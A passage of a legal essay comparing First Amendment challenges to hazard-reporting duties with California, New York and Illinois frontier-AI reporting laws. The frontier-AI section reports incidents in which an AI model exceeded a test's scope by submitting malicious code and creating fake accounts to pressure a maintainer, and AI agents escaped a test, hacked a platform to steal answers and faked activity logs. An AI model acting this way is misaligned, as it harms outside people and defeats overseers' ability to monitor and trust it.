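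The trial court must also decide whether the Scope 3 requirement is severable, meaning that the rest of SB 253 can survive without it. If it is not, the state will probably be unable to enforce any of SB 253, even though the Ninth Circuit found nothing wrong with the Scope 1 and 2 requirements. California courts ask whether the remaining text makes sense and works on its own, and whether the legislature would have passed it without the invalid part. The Scope 1 and 2 requirements seem to pass the first test easily, because that reporting was designed to start a year earlier. The Chamber could argue that they fail the second because the legislature wanted a full account of corporate emissions and would not have accepted 11 percent of the pizza maker's total. But a legislature worried about emissions would more likely have preferred some of the figures to none.

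Both sides claimed some success. In *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, Stempel (2026) called the ruling a partial victory for the business groups. Ceres, a non-profit that works with investors and companies on climate issues, had filed a brief for the state and reaffirmed its support for the laws.

Either side could ask the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case with more judges, but neither appears to have done so by early December 2026, and WilmerHale put the usual deadline at about 23 November. The losing parties can also ask the Supreme Court to review the case. PhRMA's petition against Oregon is still pending there, and if the justices take that case and narrow the definition of commercial speech, Scope 1 and 2 reports could face strict scrutiny as well.

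## Why the older duties have rarely faced a First Amendment challenge

Drug makers sued Oregon less than two years after it passed its price-reporting law, and business groups sued California less than four months after Governor Newsom signed its climate laws. The risk management plan, the newest of the four older duties, has been in force for 27 years. The only known compelled-speech claim against any of the four is one that business groups brought against OSHA in Oklahoma and later dropped.

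| | Risk management plan | Toxics Release Inventory | Adverse-event reports | Injury logs | Oregon drug prices | California climate (SB 253 and SB 261) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made by | Federal government | Federal government | Federal government | Federal government | State | State |
| Who receives it | EPA | EPA and the state | FDA | Workers and OSHA | State agency | State (SB 253); readers of the company's website (SB 261) |
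| Public access | Most of it online; scenarios in reading rooms | Online | Online | Summaries and some case data online | Online, except trade secrets | Online |
| Past or future | Hypothetical accident, plus accident history | Past | Past | Past | Past | Past (SB 253); future (SB 261) |
| Measurement or judgement | Set calculation; judgement in the alternative scenario | Measurements and estimates | Other people's accounts; some medical judgement | Records; some judgement about causes | Figures and reasons | Calculation (SB 253); judgement (SB 261) |
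| No-fault rule | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Link to safety regulation | Strong | Weak | Strong | Strong | None | None within these laws |
| Known speech challenge | None | None | None | One claim, dropped | Failed on appeal | Partly successful so far |

Only two rows come close to separating the older duties from the newer ones. The older duties are all federal, and three of them belong to a system that directly regulates safety. On the other rows, the older and newer duties overlap. For example, Oregon's reports go to an agency and describe the past, but companies still sued.

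### Reports that lawyers did not regard as speech

For most of the twentieth century, few lawyers thought the First Amendment had anything to do with a report to a regulator. Schauer points out in *The Boundaries of the First Amendment* (2004) that securities regulation, antitrust law, most of the law of evidence and much of labour law control what people say. The First Amendment "does not even show up" in these areas, so the government doesn't defend the rules by showing that they pass a demanding First Amendment test. Schauer thought that politics, culture and economics explain the amendment's boundaries better than legal doctrine does.

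In *First Amendment Coverage*, Shanor (2018) places tax returns and much of administrative regulation outside the First Amendment's coverage. She argues that the First Amendment does not apply when social norms about a practice are strong enough to make the consequences of the speech clear. If a drug company tells FDA's reviewers that a patient developed jaundice, the reviewers know that this is one unproven case and that their job is to look for others. A patient, an injury lawyer and a rival's sales representative might each interpret the same report differently. Shanor would call this second audience pluralistic, and under her theory the First Amendment applies to speech with such an audience.

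The history of injury logs fits this theory well. For 45 years the logs had a small audience of workers and inspectors, and the compelled-speech claim came within eight months of OSHA's decision to put the data online. The Toxics Release Inventory fits the theory poorly, because no chemical company is known to have called it compelled speech, even though investors, journalists and neighbours have read it since 1989 and drawn very different conclusions from it.

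There is good evidence that lawyers made the assumption Schauer describes. *The First Amendment and Securities Laws*, published by the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' group, says that the SEC routinely regulates speech yet has "avoided significant First Amendment scrutiny". In 2005, First Circuit judges rejected a compelled-speech claim that pharmacy benefit managers had brought against a Maine disclosure law, calling it "completely without merit" and seeing no point in elaborating. A lawyer advising a chemical company that year would have had to warn it to expect the same response to a similar claim.

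But such assumptions can change quickly. In 1942 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not limit government regulation of purely commercial advertising. In 1976 it struck down Virginia's ban on advertising prescription drug prices, and commercial speech has had some protection since. The law on reports to the government may be at a similar turning point. Eugene Volokh's *The Law of Compelled Speech* (2018) lists as unresolved when, if ever, the government may compel people to give it facts, as in a census answer or a tax return. The Ninth Circuit now holds that any forced disclosure of information at least triggers First Amendment scrutiny. The old assumption can explain why companies did not sue in 1990, but it explains less well why they have rarely sued in the past decade.

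### Whether the duties are simply too old

The requirements for injury logs and drug reports date from before companies had much compelled-speech law to rely on. The Oklahoma plaintiffs quoted an opinion from *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission*, decided in February 1986. California's regulator had ordered a utility to include a consumer group's newsletter with its bills, and the Supreme Court ruled for the utility.

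Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory eight months after that decision, so chemical companies could have cited it from the start. EPA issued the main risk management rule in June 1996. That August, the Second Circuit ruled for dairy companies in their compelled-speech challenge to Vermont's growth-hormone labels. Companies therefore knew by then how to bring such a case, so the age of the duties cannot explain why they brought none against EPA.

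Companies' chances of winning a First Amendment challenge improved after the older duties took effect. *The Search for an Egalitarian First Amendment* (Kessler and Pozen, 2018) describes a decade of Supreme Court rulings that showed how the First Amendment could be used to thwart economic and social regulation. Critics called this a "new *Lochner*", after a 1905 decision that struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. By the time of those rulings, companies already had staff and software for the older reports. A company facing a new duty has not yet spent money on compliance and can ask a judge to suspend the law before the first deadline, as the business groups did in California. This would be harder for a company that has filed the same form for 20 years, because it would struggle to persuade a judge that the next filing is an emergency.

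Filing deadlines also protect some old rules. The Clean Air Act gives challengers 60 days to contest a national rule, and a company that misses the deadline generally can't raise its objection when EPA later enforces the rule. With narrow exceptions, the time to challenge the 1996 rule as compelled speech ran out that summer. Companies got another chance only when EPA amended the rule, and then mainly to challenge the parts that had changed.

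The rules on drug reports and injury logs have less protection from challenge. The usual time limit for suing over a federal regulation is six years, and in *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024) the Supreme Court held that the period starts when the regulation first injures the plaintiff. The ruling let a truck stop that opened in 2018 challenge a 2011 rule on debit-card fees. A drug company founded last year could use the same reasoning to challenge FDA's 1985 regulation. No such company appears to have done so on speech grounds.

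### Agencies as the audience, and facts as the content

Requiring companies to report to an agency does not protect a law from a court challenge. All the older duties involve such a report, but so did Oregon's law and the two California internet laws that the Ninth Circuit blocked in 2024. SB 261 is unusual because it required companies to publish their climate-risk reports on their own websites, according to Jones Day's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins SB 261's Climate-Related Risk Reporting Requirements* (2025).

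Business groups challenged the requirement to file injury logs electronically with OSHA, but not the requirement that employers display Form 300A themselves. This is the opposite of what one would expect.

The Ninth Circuit did hear one challenge to a hazard message aimed directly at the public. *Environmental Defense Center v. EPA* (2003) concerned a federal rule that required operators of municipal storm sewers to teach residents about the dangers of dumping waste. The court rejected the speech claim because telling people how to dispose of toxins safely "falls short of compelling" an ideological message. A duty to report a hazard to EPA should be easier to defend than this duty to educate the public, at least where the reported information is as uncontroversial as advice on safe disposal.

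Factual content does not prevent lawsuits either. The Oklahoma plaintiffs objected to reporting headcounts and hours, and the California plaintiffs objected to reporting tonnes of carbon dioxide. Yet drug companies have written a "narrative summary and analysis" for FDA for decades, and chemical plants have chosen their own alternative accident scenarios, without any known speech claim. Factual content does help the government win. The judges upheld Oregon's reports and California's Scope 1 and 2 figures largely because they saw both as facts about a product or a company's own operations.

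No-fault rules also don't fully explain why First Amendment challenges are rare. FDA and OSHA both state that a report is not an admission of fault, but neither EPA programme has an equivalent rule for its reports, and companies have rarely challenged those programmes either.

### Reports attached to the regulation of dangerous work

A company that defeated one of the older reporting duties would still have to deal with the regulator. OSHA could send an inspector with a subpoena for the same injury records. FDA decides whether a drug stays on the market, and a company that refused to pass on reports of harm would give it a reason to withdraw the drug. EPA would still require refineries to maintain their valves and train their operators, even if they no longer had to describe this work in a plan. Oregon's law and the two California laws, by contrast, require companies to do little besides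 report, so a successful challenge would remove almost all of their obligations.

Safety regulation can also help the government in court, because a judge may treat a required report as incidental to the regulation of conduct. According to King & Spalding, Judge Nguyen asked at the January 2026 hearing on the climate laws whether California was defending them on that basis, and noted that the state already regulated emissions. Her majority opinion instead upheld the Scope 1 and 2 requirements as regulations of commercial speech.

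The older duties would have been hard to uphold as incidental to conduct after *NetChoice v. Bonta*. California had argued there that its child-safety reports were part of a law that mostly regulated what businesses did with children's data. The court refused to overlook the compelled speech "simply because other parts" of the law regulated conduct. It looked at the reporting provision by itself and found its primary effect was to compel speech.

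A risk management plan has a fair chance under that approach, because a facility can hardly prepare for a release without working out how far it might spread. The Toxics Release Inventory is in a weaker position, because section 313 requires only information. Other laws limit many of the same releases, but they probably would not help EPA, since even other parts of the same statute did not help California.

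The link to safety regulation explains why companies have not sued over three of the older duties, but it does not account for the inventory, which they have challenged in court more often than the drug-reporting rule.

### Other arguments and smaller stakes

The difference between federal and state law explains more. A company that objects to a federal regulation can argue that the agency exceeded its powers, misread the science or skipped a required procedure. If it wins, it may get all it wanted, as the makers of methyl ethyl ketone did when the D.C. Circuit ended the duty to report that solvent. Judges also prefer to decide a case on such grounds when they can avoid a constitutional question by doing so.

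Those arguments are mostly unavailable against a state statute. A federal court can't strike down a statute because the legislature had thin evidence for it, and federal courts generally don't order state officials to obey state law, which leaves challengers with constitutional claims. PhRMA argued that Oregon's law burdened interstate commerce, conflicted with a federal trade-secrets law, compelled speech and took property. In California, according to Jones Day, the trial judge narrowed a wider case to the speech claim, so speech became the main issue partly because the other claims were no longer in the case.

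This doesn't fully explain why First Amendment challenges are rare, because companies can easily add a speech claim to a case against a federal agency. The Oklahoma plaintiffs did so, and the business groups that challenged the SEC's conflict-minerals rule won on their speech claim after losing their other arguments. Chemical companies could have added a speech claim to any of their cases against EPA.

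Companies may have had little to gain from a First Amendment challenge. EPA estimated that the 2024 rule's public-information requirements would cost each facility with a plan about $1,090 a year. The safer-technology requirements would cost far more in total, and far fewer refineries and chemical plants would pay for them. A trade association with limited time and goodwill therefore has good reason to focus on fighting the technology requirements. It would also have to consider how the public would react if it claimed a constitutional right to withhold information about explosion hazards near people's homes. This explanation is plausible but hard to document, since companies rarely say why they did not sue.

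### Earlier constitutional fights over required reports

People challenged reporting and record-keeping duties in the Supreme Court long before the recent speech cases. They relied mostly on the Fourth Amendment and on the Fifth, which bars forced self-incrimination and the taking of property without compensation.

*Shapiro v. United States* (1948) arose from wartime price controls that required traders to keep sales records. The government demanded the records of a New York fruit and vegetable wholesaler and prosecuted him for illegal sales. He argued that this violated his Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination. The Court ruled against him, five to four, because the privilege did not cover records that the law required him to keep for a valid regulatory purpose. Justice Frankfurter wrote in dissent that "we are indeed living in glass houses" if a record becomes public merely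 because the law requires someone to keep it.

Two years later, *United States v. Morton Salt* extended the government's power from demanding existing records to requiring new reports. The Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to stop fixing prices and later told them to file detailed reports showing that they had obeyed. The companies called this a fishing expedition. The Court answered that an agency may check whether a corporation is obeying the law even if its only reason is "official curiosity." That was enough for a regulator in a Fourth Amendment case. A First Amendment court also asks why the public needs the information, and seventy-five years after *Morton Salt*, the California plaintiffs argued that investors' "curiosity" could not justify the climate reports.

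*California v. Byers* (1971) is the closest of these cases to hazard reporting. A California law required any driver in an accident that damaged property to stop and leave a name and address. Jonathan Byers was charged with failing to do so, and argued that complying would have helped the police prosecute him. The Court ruled for the state, again by five to four and without a majority opinion. Four justices reasoned that the law applied to all drivers, most of whom had committed no crime, and that giving one's name and address was "an essentially neutral act". Justice Harlan cast the fifth vote. He thought the risk of self-incrimination was real, but that the state could not regulate driving effectively without the information.

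The four justices' reasoning resembles modern arguments that a purely factual disclosure does little harm to the speaker. Harlan's reasoning is closer to the argument that some reports are essential to government. It suits hazard reports better, because a company's account of a chemical leak is seldom as neutral as an address.

*California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974) did include a First Amendment claim. The Bank Secrecy Act and its regulations made banks keep copies of customers' cheques and report large cash transactions. Bankers complained of unreasonable searches and excessive costs, and lost. They did not argue that the reports compelled them to speak. The First Amendment claim came from a customer, the American Civil Liberties Union, which feared that bank records would reveal its members and donors. The Court found that claim premature because the government had not asked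 for the records.

A decade later, in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the chemical company Monsanto challenged a law that let EPA disclose much of the data companies submitted to get pesticides approved and use it in considering rivals' applications. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental studies it submitted. The Court agreed that trade secrets are property and that Monsanto might be owed compensation for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law had promised confidentiality. Monsanto had no such claim for later data, because it knew the terms when it submitted them. It did not argue that publication compelled it to speak, though a company in its position might have.

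These cases gave agencies strong precedents and probably discouraged challenges to reporting duties in general. But none of the five rulings decided whether a required report violates a corporation's free-speech rights. Two of them concerned the privilege against self-incrimination, which most companies that must file hazard reports could not have used because corporations do not have it.

### The worst-case scenario as a hard case

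The worst-case release scenario tests all of these explanations, because it is hypothetical and the original law made it public. EPA issued the rule requiring it ten years after companies gained a useful compelled-speech precedent. A company could have argued that the government was forcing it to alarm its neighbours about an accident that had not happened.

A propane trade association did sue to have propane left out of the programme, and in April 1999 the D.C. Circuit temporarily suspended the rule for propane. In August, Congress gave the association much of what it wanted, in the same act that restricted public access to the scenarios. Companies that feared an online map of hypothetical disasters therefore got most of what a First Amendment suit could have won them, and got it sooner than they would have through the courts.

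This history makes the lack of a speech suit weaker evidence. Nobody knows whether chemical companies would have accepted 27 years of worst-case circles on a searchable public website. They accepted a duty to perform the calculation and file it with EPA, alongside prevention work they had to do anyway. The prescribed formula probably helped, but companies have also filed alternative scenarios, which have no such formula, without a known speech challenge. That suggests the setting, an engineering report inside a safety programme, mattered more than the exact mix of calculation and judgement.

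### Whether long use protects a law

The Supreme Court's reassurance in *NIFLA* covers both health and safety warnings "long considered permissible" and "purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products". A report on a drug's side effects isn't a warning but could plausibly fit the second category. A report on a factory's toluene emissions is not about a commercial product, and a worst-case scenario is even harder to classify. The reassurance also leaves open who must have considered a warning permissible, and for how long.

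Two later decisions give more weight to how long a type of law has been in use. In *Vidal v. Elster* (2024), the Court upheld a federal law that bars registering a living person's name as a trademark without consent, which had stopped a man from registering "Trump too small." The majority relied on the fact that content-based trademark rules had long existed alongside the First Amendment. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. It rejected strict scrutiny partly because that test would endanger ordinary age checks in shops, which are widespread and which nobody had thought raised a serious First Amendment problem. The government could make much the same argument against applying strict scrutiny to hazard reports.

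It could also point to a longer history than that of the four duties. The Accident Reports Act of 1910, passed 61 years before OSHA's first log, required railways to send a federal commission monthly accident reports under oath, and barred the use of those reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The Act is a good historical precedent for injury logs and drug reports but a poor one for the worst-case scenario, because the railways reported only accidents that had happened.

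Judge Bea, dissenting in the Oregon case, objected that a practice is not constitutional just because nobody has challenged it. Koh had called reporting duties a common feature of modern government, and Bea replied that a lawful government may demand such disclosures only within the limits of the Constitution. Koh's opinion quotes a rule that supports him, that "cases are not precedential for propositions not considered." She used it to narrow *X Corp. v. Bonta*, but it applies equally to the many inventory cases in which nobody mentioned speech.

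Bea's view has some historical support. For 41 years the Supreme Court allowed states to make public employees pay fees to unions they had not joined, and more than 20 states did so. The Court ended the practice in *Janus v. AFSCME*, the day after it decided *NIFLA*, because the fees compelled workers to subsidize speech. A Supreme Court precedent had supported those fees, and the older reporting duties have no such precedent.

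Scholars also dispute how judges should use history. Norton (2024), writing about securities law, contrasts a history-only approach, in which judges consider little more than whether the government has long regulated the speech, with a functional one, in which they consider what the regulation was for and how it worked. The legal historian Genevieve Lakier has argued that the Supreme Court relies on "bad history" when it uses the past to decide which speech deserves less protection. In *Out of Range*, Schauer accepts her historical analysis but replies that she looks only at borderline cases. People rarely litigate over the much larger body of speech that the First Amendment plainly does not cover, so historians have few judgments about it to study.

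Schauer's reply suggests treating the lack of challenges as evidence to the extent that companies had a reason to sue, an opportunity to do so and lawyers who would have spotted the argument. By that standard, the evidence is strongest for the Toxics Release Inventory. EPA has published it for 37 years, it has cost some companies money and embarrassed them, and their lawyers have attacked it on almost every other ground. The evidence is also strong for the drug-reporting rule, since drug companies have used the First Amendment so readily elsewhere. It is weaker for injury logs, because the one serious dispute over publication ended before a judge could rule on the speech question. It is weakest for worst-case scenarios, which the public has hardly been able to see.

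## Frontier AI reporting compared with the older duties

State laws on frontier AI have no long history of compliance, so a comparison with the older duties has to rest on what the AI laws require. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. No developer appears to have challenged any of the three as compelled speech, but the laws are too new for that to mean much.

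### What the three laws require

SB 53 covers general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue, are "large" frontier developers, which have more duties and are the only ones that face fines.

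| Duty under SB 53 | Who | Recipient | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers | The public, on the company's website | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days |
| Transparency report on a model | All developers; large ones add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments | The public, on the company's website | By the time the model is released |
| Summary of risks from the company's own use of its models | Large developers | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
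| Critical safety incident report | All developers | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Within 15 days of discovery |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

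A large developer must describe in its framework how it approaches ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerously capable, what it does in response, how it uses outside assessors, and how it prevents theft of the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model works). It must then follow the framework. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to follow the framework.

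New York and Illinois copied most of this. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to resemble California's law. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The final version gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. It lowered the fines in the original bill and left out third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law.

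SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026, made Illinois the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Otherwise the law closely follows the other two, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common state model.

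OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, but the state does not appear to have amended the law by early December. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's main definitions by 1 January 2027.

### A test that went wrong

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security puzzle that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real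 people and organisations.

In the worst case, the AI system submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the New York and Illinois laws use the same definition:

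| Kind of incident | Does the AISI test qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or injury | No, nobody died or was injured |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No, there was no such harm |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | No, nobody died or was injured |
| A model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably not |

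The fake accounts were plainly meant to mislead someone, and The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that AISI described "novel, potentially deceptive behaviors". But the statute's fourth category covers only deception against the developer, Anthropic, and the person misled was a software maintainer. The category also requires that the model was subverting Anthropic's controls or monitoring, and AISI was running this test with Anthropic's cyber safeguards switched off.

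Anthropic would have a weaker case on the exception for evaluations, since AISI designed the puzzle to measure hacking skill and did not expect an attack on strangers. Whether the event demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk" is debatable. An unsupervised attack on software that other people rely on resembles the cyberattacks in the definition of catastrophic risk, but one failed attempt falls far short of a billion dollars of damage.

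The best argument for reporting comes from the model's written reasoning. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the scenario in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers warn that such justifications could make models harder to monitor. A bad justification isn't necessarily a lie, but a regulator might still call it deception of whoever reads the reasoning, which in July was AISI's staff.

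The AISI test was therefore very probably not reportable. California officials took a similar view of a more serious event. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that agents built on two of its models had broken out of an internal test, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the test's answers. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

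On the facts, OpenAI's case fits the fourth category better than Anthropic's does. The agents escaped their own developer's restrictions, and outside investigators later found that they had faked parts of their activity logs. The investigators' findings came out in late August, after Snow had testified, so he may not have known about the faked logs. Arnold and Llerena (2026) considered the same question in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, also without knowing about the logs. They thought the last element, increased catastrophic risk, would be the hardest to satisfy.

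AISI could have told California about its test voluntarily, because the state's reporting system must also accept reports from members of the public.

### Incident reports beside drug reports and injury logs

The comparison with drug regulation helped shape California's SB 53. In June 2025 a working group convened by Governor Newsom published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommended an adverse-event reporting system for AI. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, drew on the group's work, according to a California State Senate press release. The group's general approach was "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the state relying on developers to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the developers' claims.

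SB 53 and the FDA rule both set a 15-day deadline, but SB 53's threshold for reporting is much higher. A drug company must report one patient's jaundice if it is serious and the label doesn't mention it. An employer must log a cut that needs stitches. Under SB 53, three of the four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, and the fourth applies only when several conditions are all met.

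A rule like FDA's, which covers serious and unexpected events, would probably have applied to the AISI test. AISI reported that the model's actions reached "an extent and severity we did not anticipate". The attack failed, but the drug rule also covers events that endanger a patient without killing anyone.

Drug companies' lawyers can also point out that filing an adverse-event report doesn't commit the company to a position on what caused the illness. An AI developer has less room to stay neutral, because SB 53's reporting form must include "the reasons the incident qualifies". A developer that files under the fourth category has to assert that its model deceived it and that the danger of a catastrophe has materially increased. SB 53 also has no equivalent of FDA's or OSHA's no-fault rules. The legislature's high threshold reduced the number of reports but made each one closer to an admission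 of fault.

The other three categories are easier to defend. Whether someone stole a model's weights and whether a person was hurt are questions about past events, much like those on an injury log. "Loss of control" is vaguer, because the statute doesn't define it.

Still, besides the reasons, a report need only give the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. Arnold and Llerena list what the public still did not know about the Hugging Face attack, such as how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had and how long OpenAI took to notice. Employers answer similar questions when they record an accident on OSHA's Form 301. These questions concern facts about the company's own operations, so California could ask them without much additional constitutional risk.

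Outsiders will see little of what developers file. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary with anonymised, aggregated information, but if only a few companies file a few reports, the office can publish little without identifying the companies. The FDA, by contrast, puts individual drug reports online every day.

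A low count will also be hard to interpret. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". OSHA has the same difficulty with warehouses that report no injuries, but it can at least compare them with thousands of others.

### Catastrophic risk assessments beside worst-case scenarios

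Two engineers who use EPA's formula for 50,000 kg of propane will get the same distance, 624 metres, but nobody has a formula for the catastrophic risk of an AI model.

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher of its two thresholds for biological danger, the one for novel chemical or biological weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests for such thresholds would reveal a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

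To reach a conclusion like Anthropic's, a developer has to choose tests that stand in for making a weapon, since it can't try the real thing. It then has to judge how well the results carry over to a laboratory and how much the model would help a skilled or unskilled person. Competent scientists could disagree at each step.

The developer also sets the threshold and can change it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an "updated threshold" for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's safety policy. There may be good reasons for the update, and SB 53 requires a developer to publish a justification when it materially changes its framework. A chemical company, by contrast, can't change the chlorine concentration that marks the edge of its worst-case circle, because EPA set it at 3 parts per million.

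The same *Risk Report* assesses risk without a formula. Anthropic concludes that its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It considers catastrophic harm from such misalignment "somewhat likely to be mitigated". It also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may be hiding more ability than it believes. These statements are careful, but they are predictive judgements of the kind that troubled the Ninth Circuit in its ruling on California's climate-risk reports.

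California has several answers to a compelled-speech claim. The developer is assessing its own product, and whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent is a technical question, unlike a company's views on future climate legislation. SB 53 doesn't prescribe the conclusion or the method. Companies have filed technical judgements with FDA and EPA for decades without a known speech claim. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, which suggests the burden is modest, though it doesn't make it lawful to compel them.

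The state could also borrow Judge Koh's argument about drug prices and call the report historical, since a developer that reports "we assessed this model in October and concluded that the risk was low" is describing something it did. But by that reasoning, a legislature could turn any compelled opinion into a fact by asking what the speaker had concluded. The panel in *X Corp. v. Bonta* was not persuaded by a similar argument that companies only had to describe their existing policies.

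### Test results and statements of risk

The AISI test makes the difference between a measurement and a forecast easier to see. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent, a measurement that anyone with the records could check. If the runs were independent, the model's underlying rate under the same conditions was probably between 11 and 35 percent.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions to find out what they can do. In that respect, the 21 percent figure is like EPA's worst-case distance, which assumes a calm night and no working alarms. A statement of risk would be "Mythos 5 is likely to attack real companies when customers use it." To draw that conclusion from the 21 percent figure, someone would have to account for the safeguards in customers' versions, the tasks customers set and how closely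 people supervise the model.

Readers could easily misunderstand both figures. But a developer can report a test result and its conditions without saying that an attack is likely, just as a chemical plant can report a worst-case scenario without saying that its tank will explode. Ordinary test results should therefore be about as easy to defend as a worst-case scenario, except that the developer, rather than the government, chose the test.

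SB 53 doesn't separate data from opinions. A large developer must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and "the results of those assessments", which could mean scores, conclusions or both. A developer challenging this provision would call it a demand for opinions, and the state would call it a demand for data.

SB 53's duty to assess also has a gap. EPA makes every covered plant calculate a worst case, but SB 53's confidential filings cover only "any assessment" of risk from internal use, and the statute sets no minimum for how thorough an assessment must be. Arnold and Llerena warn that if only an assessment triggers a report, a company has a reason to skip assessments or do them less rigorously. A large developer must describe in its framework how it assesses these risks, and must follow that framework, so it can't ignore the subject entirely, but it can still promise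 very little.

### Published frameworks beside risk management plans

A framework and a risk management plan both describe how a company tries to prevent disasters. For most chemical plants, EPA's rules already require the prevention work, and the plan summarises it. Under SB 53, by contrast, the developer decides what precautions to describe, and the statute then makes its description binding.

This gives the government a better argument than it would have for the Toxics Release Inventory. It can argue that SB 53 regulates conduct, because developers must follow their frameworks, and that nobody could check compliance unless the frameworks were published. A developer would reply that it has no conduct rule to follow until the state forces it to write one. Under the approach in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a court would probably consider the publication duty by itself.

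*X Corp.* is an awkward precedent here too. California required social media companies to explain how they defined hate speech and extremism, and it now requires AI developers to explain how they define and assess dangerous capabilities. In both cases, the state chose the subject. But few people defend a right to nerve agents, whereas many argue over which posts are hateful. The *X Corp.* panel also did not decide whether California could require a company to disclose its terms of service, which are similar to an AI developer's framework.

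Making frameworks binding discourages developers from writing detailed ones. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a model without safeguards that its framework required, as Fortune (2026) reported. The group said the model had reached the framework's "high risk" level for cybersecurity, which called for protection against deception and sabotage by the model. No court appears to have ruled on the claim. Even if the claim is wrong, it might lead lawyers to advise other developers to promise less in their frameworks.

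California's legislature could have limited this problem by requiring more of developers. An earlier draft of SB 53 required them to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and, from 2030, to hire outside auditors every year. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that legislators removed both requirements before the bill passed. Illinois has since adopted an audit requirement. An auditor can report as fact that a company skipped a promised test, but a company can still pass an audit by following a weak framework.

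### Where the resemblance breaks down

Little direct regulation backs the AI reports. FDA can take a drug off the market, and OSHA can fine an employer for an unguarded machine, but SB 53 gives no agency the power to approve or withdraw a model. If a court struck down the reporting duties, the main provisions left would be whistleblower protections and a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. SB 53 therefore resembles Oregon's drug-price law more than it does a safety programme.

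California settled on a disclosure law through compromise. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill, which would have required developers to maintain a kill switch and undergo annual audits. Eight members of Congress from California had called the bill's concerns "hypothetical". Wiener then wrote a bill based mainly on disclosure, which developers found easier to accept. Such a law can be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than a stricter one, because a rule requiring a kill switch does not compel speech.

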